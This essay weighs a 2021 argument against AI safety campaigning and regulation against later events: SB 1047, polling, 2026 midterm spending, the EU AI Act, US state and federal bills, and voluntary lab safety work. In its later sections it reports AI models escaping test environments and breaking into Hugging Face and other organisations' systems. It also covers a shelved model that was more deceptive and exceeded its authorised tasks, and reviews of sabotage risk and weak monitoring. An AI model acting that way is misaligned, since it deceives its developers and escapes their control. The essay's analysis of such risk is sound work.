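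The letter did start one quarrel among researchers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others known for work on bias and the misuse of language models replied within days that it drew attention away from harms already taking place. Campos and Schiff discuss this division between AI ethics and AI safety, and cite a criticism of the safety field as a "near-monoculture". Larks had expected researchers to object to regulation, but Gebru and Bender wanted companies regulated too and objected instead to the campaigners' priorities.

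### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 gave experts a specific bill to disagree about. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The final version would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney general sue. The legislature passed it in August, and the governor vetoed it a month later.

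Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. LeCun opposed it, as did Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng and Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Li was behind ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures that helped start the boom in neural networks. She argued that the bill would hurt universities and small companies, because large developers would stop sharing models if they could be blamed for what others did with them. Ng thought the law should regulate harmful uses rather than the technology itself. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, including some from companies that were lobbying against it.

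The "us-vs-them" division Larks had warned of appeared when some opponents of the bill attacked the people behind it. LeCun blamed the idea of existential risk on "delusional think-tanks". The political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill, and critics pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded an AI safety-testing company that might profit from the new rules. Hendrycks gave up his shares. Critics also emphasised the centre's funding from donors in effective altruism, the movement on whose forum Larks had published.

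But the two sides existed before the bill. In 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baidu was one of the three institutions whose top people Larks most wanted to persuade. LeCun had been dismissing the risk in print since at least 2019. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as below 0.01%, compared with 10 to 20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. Hinton and Bengio both became much more worried in 2023, the year the campaigning became prominent.

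The bill added bitterness and some new opponents, such as Li, whose objections were practical. She later co-led the expert group whose report shaped California's successor law, so her opposition didn't turn into a general hostility to safety law. Hers is only one case, but she is the sort of researcher Larks worried about losing.

### Voters and politicians

The public could divide over AI in two ways. Republicans and Democrats might come to hold opposite views, as they do about climate change, or the AI industry and safety campaigners might fight each other while voters of both parties hold similar views. The second kind of division does less damage, because a change of government would not necessarily undo what the campaigners win.

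Americans look fairly united on the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. Few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

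The exact figures depend on the wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

The parties differ in how worried they are about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The gap is wider among politicians. In *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*, the consultancy Penta scored Democrats and Republicans in the 2026 midterms on a scale from −100, for the most regulation, to +100, for the least. Democrats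 averaged −31.1 and Republicans +34.1, with little overlap.

Politicians have therefore divided over AI much more sharply than the people who elect them. President Trump contributed to this division with an order against state AI laws. According to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, the order went against the wishes of voters in both Republican and Democratic states. Safety campaigners had opposed this policy, which makes it hard to blame them for the gap. They could still lose the agreement found in the AP-NORC poll if Republican voters follow their party's leaders, as voters often do.

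### The 2026 midterms

The money in the midterm elections came from camps that cut across party lines. Much of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and as much again from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First, on the other side, wants binding safety rules, and its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. Both networks ran one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

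Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts the industry side's spending at $27.9 million and its opponents' at $44.4 million. The opponents' figure includes groups she calls AI populists, which care more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a different tracker that gives a slightly higher total, $79 million across 68 seats.

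The most expensive fight took place within one party. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network beat its target but did not get an opponent of regulation in his place.

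In November the network lost all three competitive races it entered, including a South Carolina Senate race on which it had spent $4.8 million. It won mostly in safe seats. When White (2026) included cryptocurrency money in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, she also found that most of the spending in competitive races went to losers. Public First's Democrats won, including Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, while most of its Republicans lost. Two populist groups between them opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that safety groups had "won big" and that strong AI legislation was now much more likely.

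Gage is more cautious about the populists' record, because most of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The same caution applies to Public First, whose candidates won or lost almost exactly along party lines. If its money had decided these races, the Republicans it backed should have done better.

It is also unclear how many people based their vote on AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5% of people put AI or data centres first in a poll that let them name any issue. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results are compatible, since people readily agree that something matters when an interviewer mentions it. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, published by The Information, credits the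 Democratic wins partly to anxiety about AI and technology, while Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Voters who did care about AI mostly had concerns other than extinction. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, lists the issues that candidates of both parties campaigned on: lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) reports that Democrats in more than 130 races ran adverts against technology companies or data centres. Unusually, an advert in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

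These results still create a problem for anyone who wants both parties to support AI safety. Public First tried to build support in each, but its allies ended up being mainly Democrats. Some of the populist groups would welcome that, since by Gage's account they hope to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. Republicans may then start to treat AI safety as their opponents' cause, even though many of their voters are worried. Larks expected campaigning to produce something like this. In 2026, though, a landslide with other causes and the president's own position contributed at least as much as campaigning did.

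### What can be put down to advocacy

Campaigning increased while AI was advancing quickly, and most of the evidence cannot separate their effects. Hinton said in 2023 that the new language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might overtake people. The pause letter was also a reaction to those models. Concern and campaigning would therefore have risen together even if neither had influenced the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has the same problem in comparing a Harvard audience with the researchers of 2023. The audience's average estimate was 50.5%, and the possible reasons include who chose to attend and more than two years of progress in AI.

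Support for more safety research rose by one point between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Perhaps neither campaigning nor ChatGPT affected researchers' views. Or perhaps, to use invented numbers, ChatGPT raised support by ten points and campaigning lowered it by nine. The published figures would be the same in either case, but the second would vindicate Larks.

Advocates can fairly claim that the large backlash among researchers didn't happen, or at least that nobody has found it. Support for safety research held up through the noisiest year of campaigning, and prominent researchers joined the campaign. Anthropic researchers gave money to Public First's super PACs, and AI-industry employees helped fund one of the populist groups, whereas Larks had imagined researchers on one side and people demanding regulation on the other. The insiders' involvement is closer to Larks's hopeful account of nuclear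 power, in which insiders had raised the concern.

Larks can fairly claim that concrete proposals provoke much more hostility than general warnings. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading companies all signed the one-sentence statement, but a year later OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 while Hinton and Bengio supported it. Advocacy also drew a rich opponent, Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, after several states had taken up AI safety bills, and targeted Bores because of his bill. Larks had worried about researchers' goodwill and said little about investors. Yet this opposition has not been very effective so far. Before the election, the industry's groups were already changing tactics, facing what Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calls a "bipartisan backlash", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in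 politics was clearly not working.

A better way to test Larks's premise would be to survey the same researchers before and after a bill, and compare those whose employers it covered with those whose employers it exempted. SB 1047 would have suited such a study well, because its $100 million threshold excluded almost every university laboratory.

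## What AI laws and voluntary safety work have delivered

Larks also preferred persuasion to legislation for reasons besides the reaction of researchers. Larks warned that AI rules might achieve nothing and that legislators might never fix them, and expected researchers who cared about safety to choose safer methods without a law. Nobody could check these claims in 2021, when no government had a law on the most advanced AI. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed one, and developers had done several years of voluntary safety work. There is still much more evidence about what the laws contain than about whether they have made AI less dangerous.

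### Europe's AI Act

Larks's 2021 review pointed out that the AI law the European Commission had proposed that April regulated particular uses of AI, such as biometric identification, and took no account of how powerful a system was. The draft covered general AI only if someone put it to a high-risk use. It also excluded military AI and did not seem to cover systems before their release. Larks concluded that much of DeepMind would be "triply exempted", because Britain had left the EU, much of the company's work came before any product, and general AI was not the draft's focus.

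Larks accepted that the institutions the law created might one day help regulate general AI, but thought the EU often leaves faulty regulations unchanged and that politicians might move on to other issues. Larks's concern here was that a weak rule would stay weak, whereas people who worry about lock-in often have in mind a strict rule that remains after it is no longer needed.

Britain's departure made little difference, since even the draft applied to any company that offered AI systems in the EU, wherever it was based. The EU removed the exemption for general AI before the law passed. After ChatGPT came out, the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. France, Germany and Italy had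 argued in late 2023 for letting the companies regulate themselves.

Under that chapter, every provider has to document its model and summarise its training data. Providers of the most powerful models also have to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Larks had found that the draft lacked a measure of a system's power, and this threshold provides a crude one.

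This does not strictly answer Larks, who doubted that the EU amends its laws after passing them. But anyone who had given up on the bad draft in 2021 would have missed the chance to improve it. The impetus for improving it came from a product that surprised politicians, much as Ngo had expected.

The EU published the law in July 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason for the delay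 was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for writing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, according to the European Parliament's timetable briefing, *AI Act*.

Besides the delay, the amendment banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives December 2026 as the ban's start date. The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose AI, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out.

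The EU amended this law within about two years of publishing it, and the process took only eight months, which counts against Larks's generalisation. But the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU gained time without fixing them. Someone with Larks's priorities could be just as dissatisfied for the opposite reason, because the amendment did nothing about research models or military AI. The weak parts of a law may last longer than the strict ones, because companies that find a rule burdensome have the money and the motive to get it changed, while no similarly wealthy group is pushing to close the gaps.

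The gap for unreleased models turned out to be serious. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Google later disclosed that their own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. According to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, the law's definition excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. The duties to test models and report incidents may therefore not apply to a model still in testing, though lawyers disagree. Larks had noticed this weakness five years earlier. The gap also matters beyond test accidents, since Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July 2026 was one it used only internally.

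The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect them, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

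The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the office judged them insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that formal cases might open that month (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

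The Commission has not yet fined anyone or recalled a model under these powers. But a regulator has already asked two companies for more information than they chose to disclose, something voluntary disclosure could not provide. This fits Larks's concession that the law's institutions might prove useful. One of those institutions is a scientific panel that advises on enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions in passing that its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had told Larks in 2018 about his centre's work with the British Parliament.

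### State laws in America

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. Larks had made almost the opposite complaint about the European draft. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. State legislators had moved away from making developers liable for harm and towards making them publish their safety practices, a change the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed partly to the fight over SB 1047.

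The table compares the vetoed bill with the state laws that followed. The New York details come from a November 2026 guide by The Paypers, and the Illinois details come from a July 2026 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed | Safety plan, means of shutting a model down, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, no release of models posing an unreasonable risk | Smaller models, however people use them |
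| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Outside audits, a bar on dangerous releases |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Outside audits, a bar on dangerous releases |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 | A bar on dangerous releases |

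California requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. They can change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. A company can therefore be penalized for violating its framework, but the law does little to ensure that the framework is strict. New York's law sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, the maximum European fine would be at least $15 million.

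The reporting rules also have a gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that California and New York mostly count an event as a critical safety incident only if it caused harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. If a model broke into another company's servers without causing such harm, the event might not qualify, even though regulators need that kind of early warning.

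It is hard to find a case in which SB 53 led a developer to withhold or redesign a model. The leading companies had published safety frameworks before the law required them, so it mainly turned an existing practice into a duty. Larks said in 2019 that technical standards usually do the same. The law may still stop companies from abandoning their frameworks when competition gets tougher. That would be a real benefit, but nobody would see it happen, because the frameworks would just stay in place.

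Illinois's audits will be a better test of whether the laws change conduct, since an outsider will check a company's claims each year. SB 1047 would have started such audits in 2026, and the two-year delay is one harm of the veto. But there is also evidence against lock-in, since California's weak law didn't prevent a stronger one in Illinois, and legislators there could build on its definitions.

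### Bills in Congress

In America, the more credible threat of lock-in comes from pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It might have overridden all three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock considered it the best federal proposal so far on the safety of advanced AI, but "net-negative as written" because of the state laws it would override. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) shared Larks's concern that a well-meant law could make things worse, but he wanted to fix the draft.

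The sponsors narrowed it. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which required independent audits and let the government suspend a model's development or release. It would still have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as FAI, a think tank that supported the bill, acknowledged. Some supporters were thinking about lock-in. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent checks on AI, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He preferred competing private verifiers who answer for the results. That arrangement would adapt more easily than a statute, but verifiers might be lenient to win developers' business.

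By early December, none of the three main federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is much closer to what Dickens and other advocates of a slowdown want. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

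None of these bills is law, and President Trump would have to sign any that passed. But they show that stronger proposals have followed weak laws. Bullock traces the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. People who had already drafted bills were ready when the issue gained attention. This supports Ngo's argument for preparing rather than Larks's advice to wait, but it is weak evidence about whether the bills would work.

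### What developers did on their own

OpenAI provided an apparent success for the research flywheel, Larks's alternative to regulation. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

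OpenAI gave up a product launch because its own staff found the model unsafe, though no regulator had ordered it to. Larks hoped for this sort of decision. The sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company's conduct earlier in the year was less reassuring. The 虎嗅网 analysis cites safety experts who found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications from a model during tests in May, two months before the company confirmed the Hugging Face break-in, and had let training continue. Outsiders have little say in whether the company stops a model or carries on with it.

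Anthropic's risk reports give a fuller view of how well voluntary safety work is going. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company published it with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of this kind of risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also disclosed several lapses. The ones the blogger thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* include running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

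METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

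This is awkward for Larks's theory, because the flywheel was supposed to reduce risk through safer techniques. If METR is right, risk was low in July 2026 more because the models were limited than because of a decade of safety research, and each new generation of models is less limited. A defender of Larks could answer that alignment research still had time to mature, and that nobody knows how much worse the models would have been without it. METR's judgement also covers only one company on one date.

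The reviews show that voluntary work can do some things better than the present laws. Anthropic gave METR confidential material and let it publish criticism, which goes beyond what SB 53 requires. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of models automating research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response. But a reviewer who depends on a company's invitation can correct its reasoning but has no power to stop its models, and other developers don't have to invite anyone.

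### Voluntary choice and outside pressure

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after European enforcement began, and barely two weeks after the Commission's spokesman told AI companies to get their models under control. California's law also gave some legal force to the company's published promises. Releasing the model could have broken that law if the standard it failed was part of OpenAI's safety framework, though the company had more freedom if the standard was purely internal. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. All of these considerations favored shelving the model, so the decision doesn't show which of them would have been enough on its own.

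Bowman and colleagues described Anthropic's pilot report as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own safety policy. It appeared in October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53 but before the law took effect. Voluntary practice therefore came first in this case, and legislators could point to it when deciding what to require of every company. This suggests that legislation and voluntary work conflict less than Larks assumed, since companies develop a practice and the law then extends it to those that would not have adopted it.

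Slowing down is harder for one company to do alone, because it may only hand its lead to a competitor. Larks raised a coordination problem of this kind in 2016. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. Larks had hoped that leaders in the field would come to take the danger seriously, and by then many did. But OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in November, and Hamish Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Soares that even staff at the laboratories "feel powerless to control the pace of change".
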